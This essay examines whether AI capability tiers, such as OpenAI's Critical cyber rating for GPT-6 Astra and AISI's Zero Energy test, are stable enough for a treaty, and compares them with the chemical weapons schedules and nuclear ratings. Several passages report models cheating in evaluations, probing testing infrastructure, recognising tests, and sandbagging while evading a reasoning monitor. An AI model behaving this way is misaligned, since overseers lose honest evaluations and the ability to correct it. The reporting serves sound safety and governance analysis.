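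On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level. The company had concluded this the night before, after several days of strong test results and expert assessments. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring every use in which the model could act through tools, and planned to have government agencies test it.

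By August 18 OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company gave both the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay was due to the possible Critical rating alone. The new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. According to OpenAI, the large run restarted on August 28, four days before the company confirmed the rating.

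That rating rested on several kinds of evidence. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test in which a model receives a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine and tries to turn it into a working attack. But some of those flaws were old enough to have appeared in Astra's training data. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws made public more recently. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on it and used two previously unreported flaws in the process.

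OpenAI's experts then gave Astra a widely used browser and an operating system to attack. They could supervise the model for safety but could not offer ideas or steer it away from dead ends. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts found that its copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official release, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. In the operating system, Astra turned an ordinary user's access into full control in less than 12 hours.

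Astra succeeded less completely in tests by Irregular, an outside security company. In Irregular's FrontierCyber tests on real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found serious, previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But it did not break into any fully hardened target and solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest class, "Elite".

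An assessor who had seen only Irregular's results could reasonably have left Astra at High, because OpenAI's definition of Critical depends on whether a model can defeat hardened targets. OpenAI had seen Astra defeat two such targets and concluded that it could defeat many well-protected systems. This was a sensible forecast of what a determined attacker could achieve, but another assessor might have asked for more than two examples.

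OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, first to a limited set of organizations and then to paying customers. It reserved the model's most powerful cybersecurity abilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

### The British test

Three months later, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a check on the rating. The check uses cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range modeled on a small, weakly defended company. The institute then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way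 in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| Model | OpenAI's cyber rating | Runs in which it took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The UK institute said its test results supported OpenAI's view that both models meet the Critical threshold. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. As Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

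This is the best evidence so far that two organizations using different tests can draw the same boundary between tiers. The range separated a model that OpenAI had rated High from two it had rated Critical, and the gap is unlikely to be luck. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were 75%, it would succeed twelve times in a row only about 3% of the time.

The test was still easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute also switched off the model's cyber safeguards, which makes sense for grading ability, but the results therefore don't show what an ordinary user could do. It published its view after OpenAI had announced both ratings, so this was not a blind second opinion. In a stricter check, the institute would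 have graded all three models before learning what OpenAI had decided.

### Claude and Gemini in the same domain

When AISI published these results, it had not tested other companies' models on Zero Energy, though it expects to. The older range, The Last Ones, allows a partial comparison. AISI reports that Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of its 32 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. On the hardest of AISI's separate hacking tasks, Digital Today reports average success rates of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos.

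By these measures the two models were about equally capable. OpenAI had treated its leading models as High in cybersecurity since February, but Anthropic has no cyber threshold, so Mythos Preview had no corresponding grade. An official could still use the British results to place the model near OpenAI's High.

Google DeepMind has a cyber threshold, which it calls a Critical Capability Level (CCL). In 2025 it found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed the alert threshold but had not reached the CCL. That grade came from the company's own tests, and an official could not use it to tell whether a current Gemini model would defeat Zero Energy.

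A single institute can also compare models from different countries without the developers agreeing on what "High" means. AISI ran the same cyber tests on open and closed models and found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

Such tests can't rank models finely when each model gets only a few runs. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for the first version. But two models that both had a 45% chance of success per attempt would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. If a tier required success in at least half of attempts, chance would partly determine which models near that threshold qualified, unless testers ran many more attempts.

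### What changes a result

Assessors' budgets strongly affect their results. According to AISI, raising the usual limits on computing power changes how capable a model appears, how hard a task it can complete and how fast the field seems to be advancing. In Zero Energy, half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs cost $168 or more. An assessor who stopped every run at $100 would have recorded failures in at least half of them, and might have called the model unreliable.

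The software around a model can matter as much. When OpenAI's experts tested Astra on the browser and the operating system, they let it direct up to 64 helper agents, which a smaller laboratory might not have provided. The consulting firm Booz Allen published an index that ranked models by the threat they posed, but adding a cheap piece of software erased the ranking, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. If that is typical, a grade applies to a model together with its tools, and two assessors could expect the same grade only if they used the same tools.

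Even the institute's own test conditions have changed. It originally gave agents internet access because real attackers have it. In August it disclosed that agents with this access had acted against real people during one of its cyber tests. It paused its riskiest tests, and by October 1 it had tightened internet access and was ready to resume most of its work (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Tests under the new controls are safer, but their results may not be comparable with earlier ones.

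Assessors also have to choose what to count. On CyScenarioBench, another of Irregular's tests, Astra solved 9 of 10 challenges at least once but succeeded in 59% of its attempts. The first figure is more relevant if an attacker can keep trying, and the second if the attacker has a single chance.

Difficulty labels are not much help in defining a tier such as "solves Hard challenges", because models' success rates do not always fall as the labelled difficulty rises. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the Easy challenges in FrontierCyber, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones.

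Models sometimes get high scores by cheating. AISI has found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations and treats the cases it detected as a minimum. In one test that was impossible to solve because of a setup mistake, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. OpenAI stopped using one of its biology tests partly because versions of the model had used the name of a hidden variable, which included "single_true", to work out how many correct answers to expect. Assessors who read only the final score would miss such cheating, but they might catch it if they read the model's steps.

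### Models that suspect a test

Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, but a model that recognizes a test could also deliberately underperform to look less capable. In April, AISI reported that an AI agent in a sealed-off test environment had worked out which organization was running it, despite precautions against this. Good behavior in a test is weaker evidence when the model suspects that someone is checking. Monitoring may not make up for this, because AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening.

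OpenAI used a test built from the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether its models Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing their assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI later warned that this result does not establish that Astra would behave reliably elsewhere, and that readers should consider it alongside the evidence that Astra can tell when it is being tested.

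For capability tiers, the main worry is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to hide what it was doing, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect Astra sandbagging in secret. These experiments show that Astra can hide its abilities when told to, but they don't show that it does so unprompted.

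A model that suspects it is being tested may try less hard and score below its ability. This casts little doubt on Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity, because a model can't fake a break-in by trying less hard. It casts more doubt on lower ratings, such as Astra's ratings below High in AI research and below Critical in biology. If models get better at recognizing tests, assessors in different countries should find it easier to agree that a model has an ability than that it lacks one.

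### Joint tests by national institutes

Governments have been testing models together since 2024. The British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published the results that November and December. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cybersecurity.

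An international network of institutes has run wider exercises. In the first, in late 2024, members tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in method could affect the results. A later exercise, which AISI described in July 2025, tested how agents handled fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity threats. When the network met again in Seoul in July 2026 to work on shared good practice, it still listed open questions about measurement.

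This work shows that institutes can share models, methods and conclusions. It provides less evidence of how often they would agree if they worked separately, because a joint assessment produces one verdict. The British and American institutes are also long-standing partners. Comparing the verdicts of a Chinese institute and an American one, each with a national company to protect, would be a much harder test of agreement and more relevant to a treaty.

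### Where grades are repeatable now

Cybersecurity is the only domain where separate assessors could probably give the same grade today, and only to models that are clearly above or below a threshold. A second team can check the record to see whether a model took over a network. To make the grade repeatable, the assessors would have to share a range, a spending limit, a set of tools and a minimum number of runs. They would also need new ranges often, because a range that every leading model can beat no longer separates them. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the Zero Energy range to last much longer than it did.

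For known biological weapons, assessors could agree on test scores and, if they adopted the same rule for handling uncertainty, on whether to treat a model as dangerous. Their agreement would mean that nobody can rule out the danger, which is enough to justify safeguards but does not show that the model would help a novice. The line for new weapons is much less settled because it depends on thresholds that small groups of experts chose for tests only loosely related to making a pathogen.

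Assessors could not yet grade automated research consistently. Anthropic and METR have already disagreed about the same models, and each company tests with its own code and staff. Thresholds that depend on a model's willingness to deceive or sabotage would be at least as hard to apply, because a tester could find no misbehavior in a hundred trials and still not know whether the model had recognized them all as tests.

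## Do the definitions stay fixed, and do they bind?

Even if assessors agreed on how to test a model, a treaty would still need definitions that last from one year to the next. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023. OpenAI has issued two versions of its framework and is writing a third. Google DeepMind went from version 1.0 to version 3.1 in less than two years.

The companies' reasons for these changes matter. A clarification makes the wording plainer without reducing anyone's duties. A relaxation frees a model or a company from a duty that the old text imposed, whatever reason the company gives. A company can also tighten or loosen its rules in response to evidence, so some changes are both a response to evidence and a relaxation.

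| Date | Change | Company's reason | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic uses "ASL" only for safeguards | Safeguards can then follow specific abilities | Clarification |
| October 2024 | Anthropic makes autonomous replication a checkpoint | The abilities it first described did not call for ASL-3 | Relaxation after rethinking the danger |
| April 2025 | OpenAI drops its Low and Medium levels | They played no part in decisions | Clarification |
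| April 2025 | OpenAI drops persuasion | It does not fit the criteria for severe harm | Relaxation |
| May 2025 | Anthropic excludes more insiders from ASL-3 security | Theft by staff adds little to the risk | Relaxation |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind adds manipulation | Its research on how AI manipulates people | Response to evidence; stricter |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause | Careless rivals might continue | Relaxation |
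| April 2026 | Google DeepMind adds TCLs | To notice less extreme risks sooner | Stricter |
| April 2026 | Anthropic explains what "double" the rate of progress means | Readers found the wording ambiguous | Mostly clarification |
| May 2026 | Anthropic redefines help with new weapons | To match the danger better | Unclear |
| July 2026 | Anthropic excludes steady progress from its research threshold | A steady trend might simply continue | Clarification that narrows the threshold |

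### Clarifications

The change to "ASL" is the simplest case. Anyone comparing documents from different years needs to know about it, but it did not weaken any obligation.

Anthropic's changes to its automated-research threshold are harder to classify. In February 2026, a model met the threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean either the growth of AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic chose the first meaning and said that the substance had not changed significantly. The policy's changelog, however, mentions "some substantive changes".

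The distinction could change a result, because if AI doubled researchers' productivity but progress rose by only half, the company would have crossed the threshold on one reading but not the other. The new text also drops the dated comparison period and instead compares progress partly with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. An outsider could try to measure progress between 2018 and 2024, but cannot look up what Anthropic would have expected.

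OpenAI's 2023 framework graded models as Low, Medium, High or Critical in four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy. The current framework drops Low and Medium, so a nearly harmless model and one just short of High get the same grade. This had little practical effect because OpenAI could already release models at either level. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, still regrets the change because the lower levels helped outsiders compare models. Mowshowitz had used them to grade GPT-4 Turbo to one decimal place.

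### Responses to evidence

When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. In one domain, its tests had not been designed to establish the sixfold safety margin the policy required. The next version extended the deadline to six months and removed the margin. Anthropic explained that the short deadline had forced staff to put frequent testing ahead of better testing.

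The explanation is plausible, and Anthropic disclosed the lapses itself. But the company had failed to follow two of its own rules and replaced both with looser ones. Other members of a treaty would probably be suspicious of a state that did the same.

All three companies have also downgraded autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without help. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) had a CCL for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, a model was Critical if it could profitably survive and replicate with minimal instruction. Google DeepMind has since dropped that CCL, and OpenAI has moved the ability to its Research Categories. Anthropic made the ability a checkpoint, which meant that reaching it would prompt more tests and faster work on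 safeguards but would no longer automatically trigger stronger safeguards.

This agreement suggests that the first thresholds may have been premature, although the companies read one another's policies and may not have reached it independently. Mowshowitz disagrees with OpenAI's decision and cites results from RepliBench, a test of replication abilities, as a sign that models were already getting close. Ministers in Seoul had also named self-copying as a danger. A treaty based on the companies' mid-2024 texts would probably have included a tier that none of them now uses.

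The companies reached different conclusions about persuasion within five months. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025. In May, Anthropic wrote that it did not yet understand the capability well enough to include it. In September, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced Google DeepMind's manipulation CCL, which builds on the company's research into how generative AI manipulates people.

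Mowshowitz suspects that OpenAI dropped persuasion because its framework covers only immediate or irreversible harm, and argues that persuasion could become irreversible because the people who might stop it would no longer want to. That objection would be hard to dismiss if a model reached OpenAI's old Critical threshold, which described content that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

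### Relaxations

Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause is the clearest relaxation, but the company also changed the burden of proof. Under the May 2025 policy, if Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Under version 3.4, the company need only discuss whether it believes it has crossed a threshold. In November 2026 Anthropic said it did not believe Mythos 5.2 met the automated-research threshold but called the assessment uncertain, so the old rule might well have required it to act as though the model had met it.

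Anthropic's policy also used to have a lower research threshold, for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to make a written case that it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold but that ruling it out was becoming difficult. Two weeks later, Anthropic issued a rewritten policy without the threshold. The duty partly remained, because Anthropic had already promised to report on sabotage risks for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and its Risk Reports now cover those risks.

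Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard on May 14, 2025, eight days before it released its first model under ASL-3. It reasoned that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to make this possible. It also thought the employees who could steal the weights were too few to affect the risk much. The argument is sensible, but Anthropic lowered the standard just before it first had to meet it.

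Google DeepMind also removed useful details. In 2024, its first AI-research threshold included the example of a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress. The current version requires only that progress be "substantially" faster. The 2024 framework also had a separate threshold for helping experts develop new biological threats, and the current framework has no equivalent. But the new framework is stricter in one respect. On at least one reading of "any team", a model now needs to automate only one team's work at about the cost of human labor, whereas it once had to automate the whole research process at a fraction of that cost.

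Commentators disagree about OpenAI's 2025 release rule. Fortune (2025) says the company is now willing to release "high risk" models, after earlier promising to release nothing above "medium risk". Mowshowitz calls the change a rather large retreat from OpenAI's commitments but finds little practical difference for High models. The old rule let OpenAI use safeguards to bring the risk down to Medium before release, and the new one lets it release a High model once the safeguards are good enough. Mowshowitz is more convincing on the practical effect, because "high" used to describe the risk that remained after safeguards and now describes what a model can do. Mowshowitz also thinks OpenAI strengthened its biology thresholds and left its cyber thresholds essentially unchanged.

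### What happened when a model reached Critical

OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but it was still rewriting the framework when it rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity. The rule that development must halt until safeguards exist did not force a halt after the rating, because OpenAI announced safeguards for critical capabilities along with the rating. However, OpenAI had already restricted work on Astra for several weeks.

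Some of the new requirements also use a threshold other than High or Critical. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes monitoring that checks a model's internal activity at every token and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI requires this monitoring during reinforcement learning for every model at least as capable as Sol. Another developer would have to compare its own model with Sol before it could apply this threshold.

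The Critical rating affected OpenAI's actions, but the company wrote the detailed requirements when it needed them. OpenAI can also change the definition of Critical. Anthropic can change its own definitions too, but its board must approve changes to its policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic may publish a new version of the policy as late as the day it takes effect.

### Duties that depend on rivals

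All three companies also allow their competitors' behavior to affect what they must do, even if their definitions stay the same.

**OpenAI** may weaken its safeguards in response to a less careful rival only if it rigorously confirms the rival's release, avoids meaningfully increasing the overall risk and remains more protective than the rival. It must also share information that supports this last claim. Fortune took the clause to mean that OpenAI might release a Critical model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause allows this, but only if OpenAI meets those conditions. Under a less noticeable passage in the framework, which has no such conditions, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient.

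**Google DeepMind** may treat the weak protections on comparable public models as a reason to release its own. It may also accept weaker security for its model weights if that matches what other developers do.

**Anthropic** may make a similar argument about marginal risk if its board and trust approve. It must then publish how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how much the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to encourage regulation. It must also acknowledge when the absolute risk is high, even if its own share is small.

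The policy has a separate list of commitments related to competitors. Two can require Anthropic to delay a model, when the company is clearly in the lead or when every competitor at the same level has strong safeguards. Under a third, if a rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it but need not delay a model while doing so.

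### Two developers watching each other

Suppose that two developers, A and B, both have OpenAI's clause and that their safeguards both start with a score of 100 out of 100. As long as each knows the other's score, neither can use the clause, because neither has a less careful rival. They also could not both justify weaker safeguards by pointing to each other, because they cannot each be more protective than the other.

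Mistakes could still drive them both down. Say each developer underestimates the other's score by 10 points and tries to stay 5 points above what it sees:

| Step | What the developer sees | Its new score |
|---|---|---|
| A looks at B | 90 | 95 |
| B looks at A | 85 | 90 |
| A looks again | 80 | 85 |
| B looks again | 75 | 80 |

Both would sincerely believe they were the more careful company. Each step might also seem too small to increase the overall risk meaningfully. OpenAI requires rigorous confirmation, which is meant to prevent this kind of mistake but depends on what rivals reveal. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says it is very unclear how much assurance OpenAI would need even for its own safeguards against misuse. Comparing those safeguards with a rival's would be harder still.

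A rule that lets a company match its rival, as Google DeepMind's security provision does, can weaken protection even when the developers have perfect information. If developer B's protection accidentally drops, developer A may decide that the lower level is enough. When B finds the fault, it can cite A's lower level as a reason to repair only part of it. Accidental gaps can last a long time. Anthropic's contractor platforms, for example, ran without bioweapon filters for eleven months.

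Under Anthropic's commitments, by contrast, the duty to delay a model depends on strong evidence about competitors. If two developers with highly capable models both have these commitments and can prove that their safeguards are strong, each must delay its models if necessary to match the other. The commitments do not require a delay if both developers are careless, or if both are careful but cannot prove it. Game theorists call this kind of situation an assurance game, in which each side is willing to cooperate if it can be confident that the other will.

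The companies have sometimes been more cautious than these clauses require. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet seen a careful developer pause while others moved ahead without strong safeguards. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused frontier training efforts in August and shifted resources toward safety. OpenAI later withheld its GPT-6.1 Astra model over safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November. None of these decisions depended on a rival agreeing to do the same.

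But such caution may not last. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for about two weeks and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. These cases show that a company can act alone, at least for a while, but they are little evidence of what it would do if pausing meant losing its lead.

### Too unstable for a treaty?

One reading of this history is that the companies' definitions change too often for a treaty to use them. Anthropic revised its automated-research threshold twice within five months of the 2026 rewrite. Google DeepMind replaced a number with an adverb. If states copied either definition, the company that wrote it could soon abandon it.

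This is a good objection for automated research, autonomous replication and persuasion, but a weaker one for known weapons and cyberattacks. Since May 2025, Anthropic has removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its threshold for known weapons and limited it to weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. But it has kept the central idea, and it still describes the person whom a dangerous model helps in the same words. If Mowshowitz is right, OpenAI's cyber thresholds barely changed between 2023 and 2025. The companies' definitions have therefore changed least in the areas where they also match best.

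The other reading is that competition makes the rules unstable, so a treaty that bound every major developer would make them steadier. Anthropic's explanation supports this reading, since the company says it stopped promising certain safeguards unconditionally because careless rivals could move ahead while it paused. A treaty with inspections could give each developer the evidence about its rivals that Anthropic's commitments require. OpenAI would also have less reason to use its clause if its rivals had to maintain comparable safeguards.

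The timing of several changes also fits the explanation that competition caused them. Anthropic narrowed its security standard just before first applying it, and removed its lower research threshold soon after saying it was difficult to rule out that a model had reached it. OpenAI published its 2025 framework just before releasing its o3 model. However, companies read their rules most closely when they are about to apply them, so the timing does not show that competition was the cause.

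Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause is the only change in the table that a company attributed to competition. A treaty covering every developer close to the frontier might have made that promise easier to keep. It would not have prevented Anthropic's later changes to the automated-research threshold, which the company made because it had trouble defining what to measure.

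## What a treaty would need from a tier definition

Anthropic can rewrite its policy by a board vote, but a treaty binds governments that may distrust one another. A capability tier in a treaty would therefore have to meet five requirements. It must mean the same thing to every party, specify the event that puts a model in the tier, and attach a duty to that event. The parties also need a way to check that each member is carrying out the duty and a way to amend the tier without reopening the whole agreement.

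Governments can act on dangerous models without a treaty or a shared tier definition. In June 2026 the American government in effect curbed the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* by ARI, an American advocacy group. These steps affected two companies but gave other governments no rule to apply to their own developers.

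### How the chemical schedules work

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, passes all five tests, though some more easily than others. It sorts toxic chemicals and their ingredients into three schedules, using criteria in the *Annex on Chemicals* from the OPCW, the organization that carries out the treaty. Schedule 1 is for chemicals that states have made or used as weapons, or that pose a similarly high risk, and that have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals pose a significant risk, but industry does not make them in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 chemicals may also have served as weapons, but industry may make them in bulk.

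The schedules therefore rank chemicals by peaceful usefulness as well as danger, which would be awkward for AI. A model that provides detailed information about viruses is useful to vaccine researchers, but the same information might help a terrorist. Under the chemical criteria, the model could be treated like a Schedule 3 substance, which carries the lightest duties, however dangerous it was.

Chemists can easily agree on what an entry in the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules covers, because it describes a molecular structure. One entry from 2019 covers a family of nerve agents, including some with no known registry number, by specifying which groups of atoms may attach to a common core and how many carbon atoms each may have. A chemist in any country can compare a molecule with that formula and get the same answer. An AI capability tier defined as "meaningful help to a novice" gives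 evaluators no such formula to check a model against.

The trigger is usually a quantity. A plant site must declare its activities if it handles more than 1 kilogram a year of the most tightly controlled Schedule 2 chemicals, 100 kilograms of other chemicals in part A of that schedule, or 1 tonne of those in part B. Inspections begin at ten times each amount, under the *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. For Schedule 3, a site must declare production above 30 tonnes, as UKNA's *Annual anticipated electronic declaration for Schedule 3 Chemicals* (2025) explains, and is open to inspection above 200 tonnes. The lower figure tells the inspectors where to look without obliging them to visit every small producer. (UKNA is the British office that deals with the treaty.)

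The inspections also differ by schedule. The figures below come from UKNA's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016).

| | Sites open to inspection | Minimum notice | Longest inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Any declared production facility | 24 hours | No limit |
| Schedule 2 | Above 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes, depending on the chemical | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | Above 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

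At a Schedule 2 site, inspectors read records, look at the equipment and take samples to check that nobody is making an undeclared chemical. They choose sites so that companies can't predict when they will be inspected. Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site, declared or not, in another member state at 12 hours' notice. According to UKNA, no state has ever done so, which means that the treaty's strongest tool is untested and inspectors mostly verify what states have told them.

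The convention's lists of chemicals do not have to be complete, for two reasons. Inspectors may visit plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year of unlisted organic chemicals, because those plants could switch to dangerous ones. The convention also forbids using any toxic chemical as a weapon, listed or not, so the ban covers poisons that nobody foresaw. An AI treaty could similarly forbid states to help anyone build a biological weapon with any model, whatever its tier, and use tiers only to decide which models need inspection.

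### Six hundred days to add a chemical

An ordinary amendment to the Chemical Weapons Convention needs a special conference at which a majority of all members vote in favor and none votes against, and all those in favor must then ratify it. *Article XV*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, also contains a quicker procedure for technical matters, which covers every change to the schedules. The OPCW's director-general evaluates a proposal within 60 days, and the Executive Council, a smaller group of states, makes a recommendation within 90 days. If no member objects in the next 90 days, the change takes effect 180 days after the director-general announces it. If a member does object, the question goes to the full conference.

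States first changed the schedules in 2019, after someone used a Novichok nerve agent, which was not on any schedule, in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018. A second exposure that June led to a death. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of such chemicals on October 16, 2018, and the council recommended the change on January 14, 2019, according to OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). Russia objected. It had already proposed its own additions, which it revised after talks with the other three countries, according to OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). The conference adopted both proposals on November 27, 2019, and they bound every member from June 7, 2020.

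The change took effect 600 days after it was proposed. Without the objection, it could have taken about 360. Had states proposed an AI tier on April 15, 2025, the day OpenAI published its current framework, the same 600-day timetable would have brought it into force on December 6, 2026. Between those dates, Anthropic released its first model under ASL-3, OpenAI rated a model Critical, and AISI's hardest cyber range was created and beaten.

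The delay mattered less for Novichok than it would for AI. The Arms Control Association notes that using the agent as a weapon was already illegal, so the listing added declarations and inspections to an existing ban. The listing also cost industry little. *Amendment of the Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Regulations 1997* reports that Australia's safeguards office, ASNO, consulted industry and found no past or present interest in making the chemicals in the country. An AI tier might restrict some of the most valuable products in the world, and the states proposing and opposing it would know which companies stood to lose.

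### Fukushima's rating and the biosafety levels

Countries have rated their own nuclear accidents on a shared scale, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), since the early 1990s. Japan provisionally rated the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident at level 5 on March 18, 2011, then raised the rating to level 7, the highest, on April 12.

METI's *INES Rating on the Events* (2011), from Japan's industry ministry, shows the calculation. Cesium-137 does more radiological harm than the same activity of iodine-131, so the scale's manual converts it into an equivalent amount of iodine, by a factor of about 40. Japan's nuclear safety agency estimated that the plant had released 1.3 × 10¹⁷ becquerels of iodine and 6.1 × 10¹⁵ of cesium:

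1.3 × 10¹⁷ + (40 × 6.1 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁷

Level 7 begins at several times 10¹⁶. A separate government commission estimated the release at 6.3 × 10¹⁷, about 70% more than the agency did, but either figure puts the accident at level 7. When tiers are wide, estimates can differ that much without changing the classification, but accidents of very different sizes can also get the same level. Chernobyl, also level 7, released roughly ten times as much.

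The higher rating reflected a changed estimate of the release, not a worsening accident. The Consulate General of Japan in Atlanta's *INES Scale Reassessment of the Accident at the Fukushima Dai-ichi* (2011) reports that most of the release took place in the first few days. Japan had also changed the unit it rated. It had first rated parts of the disaster separately, with a 3 for the overall effect on one plant and a 5 for a loss of cooling, according to World Nuclear News' *Fukushima moved to Level 7* (2011). States grading AI would similarly have to choose whether to rate a model, a version of it, or the whole system in which it runs.

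Japan took 25 days to raise the Fukushima accident's INES rating from 5 to 7. OpenAI took the same time in 2026 to go from saying that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra to confirming one. A treaty should expect such revisions and allow provisional grades. But an initial error matters less on INES, because governments use it to tell the public how serious an event is, and not to license reactors. If a treaty uses tiers to decide which models can be released, a model graded one tier too low might reach the public before anyone corrects the grade.

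Biosafety levels carry duties, and Anthropic loosely modelled its ASLs on them. For decades, many laboratories matched a pathogen's risk group to a level of containment, from ordinary benches up to sealed suites. The World Health Organization's laboratory manual, a de facto global standard since 1983, moved away from this in its fourth edition (2020). WHO (2021) announced the edition as more flexible than the "conventional equation of pathogen risk group and biosafety level". Each laboratory should now consider the work it does as well as the pathogen. For example, laboratories took very different precautions for rapid COVID-19 tests, genetic tests and growing live virus, although all three involved the same virus.

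The manual still describes graded precautions, including heightened control measures and maximum containment. ABSA's *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual* explains that a laboratory chooses them after assessing the risk of the work. The pathogen no longer determines the precautions automatically. Anthropic made a similar change in 2026, when it kept ASL-3 as a name for safeguards and put written risk arguments at the center of its policy.

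By contrast, an American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would give federal agencies six months to define AI hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards. The levels would be modeled on biosafety levels and the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities, and would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

A fixed link between a tier and a duty is much easier for a treaty inspector to enforce than a government's judgment about its own circumstances. This matters because the government may want to do as little as possible, while the laboratories the WHO advises mostly want to be safe. The WHO's argument about laboratories is good, and it would apply to models if the only aim were to use safeguards efficiently. But some wasted safeguards may be acceptable if they make a treaty easier to enforce.

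### Why treaty drafts count computing power

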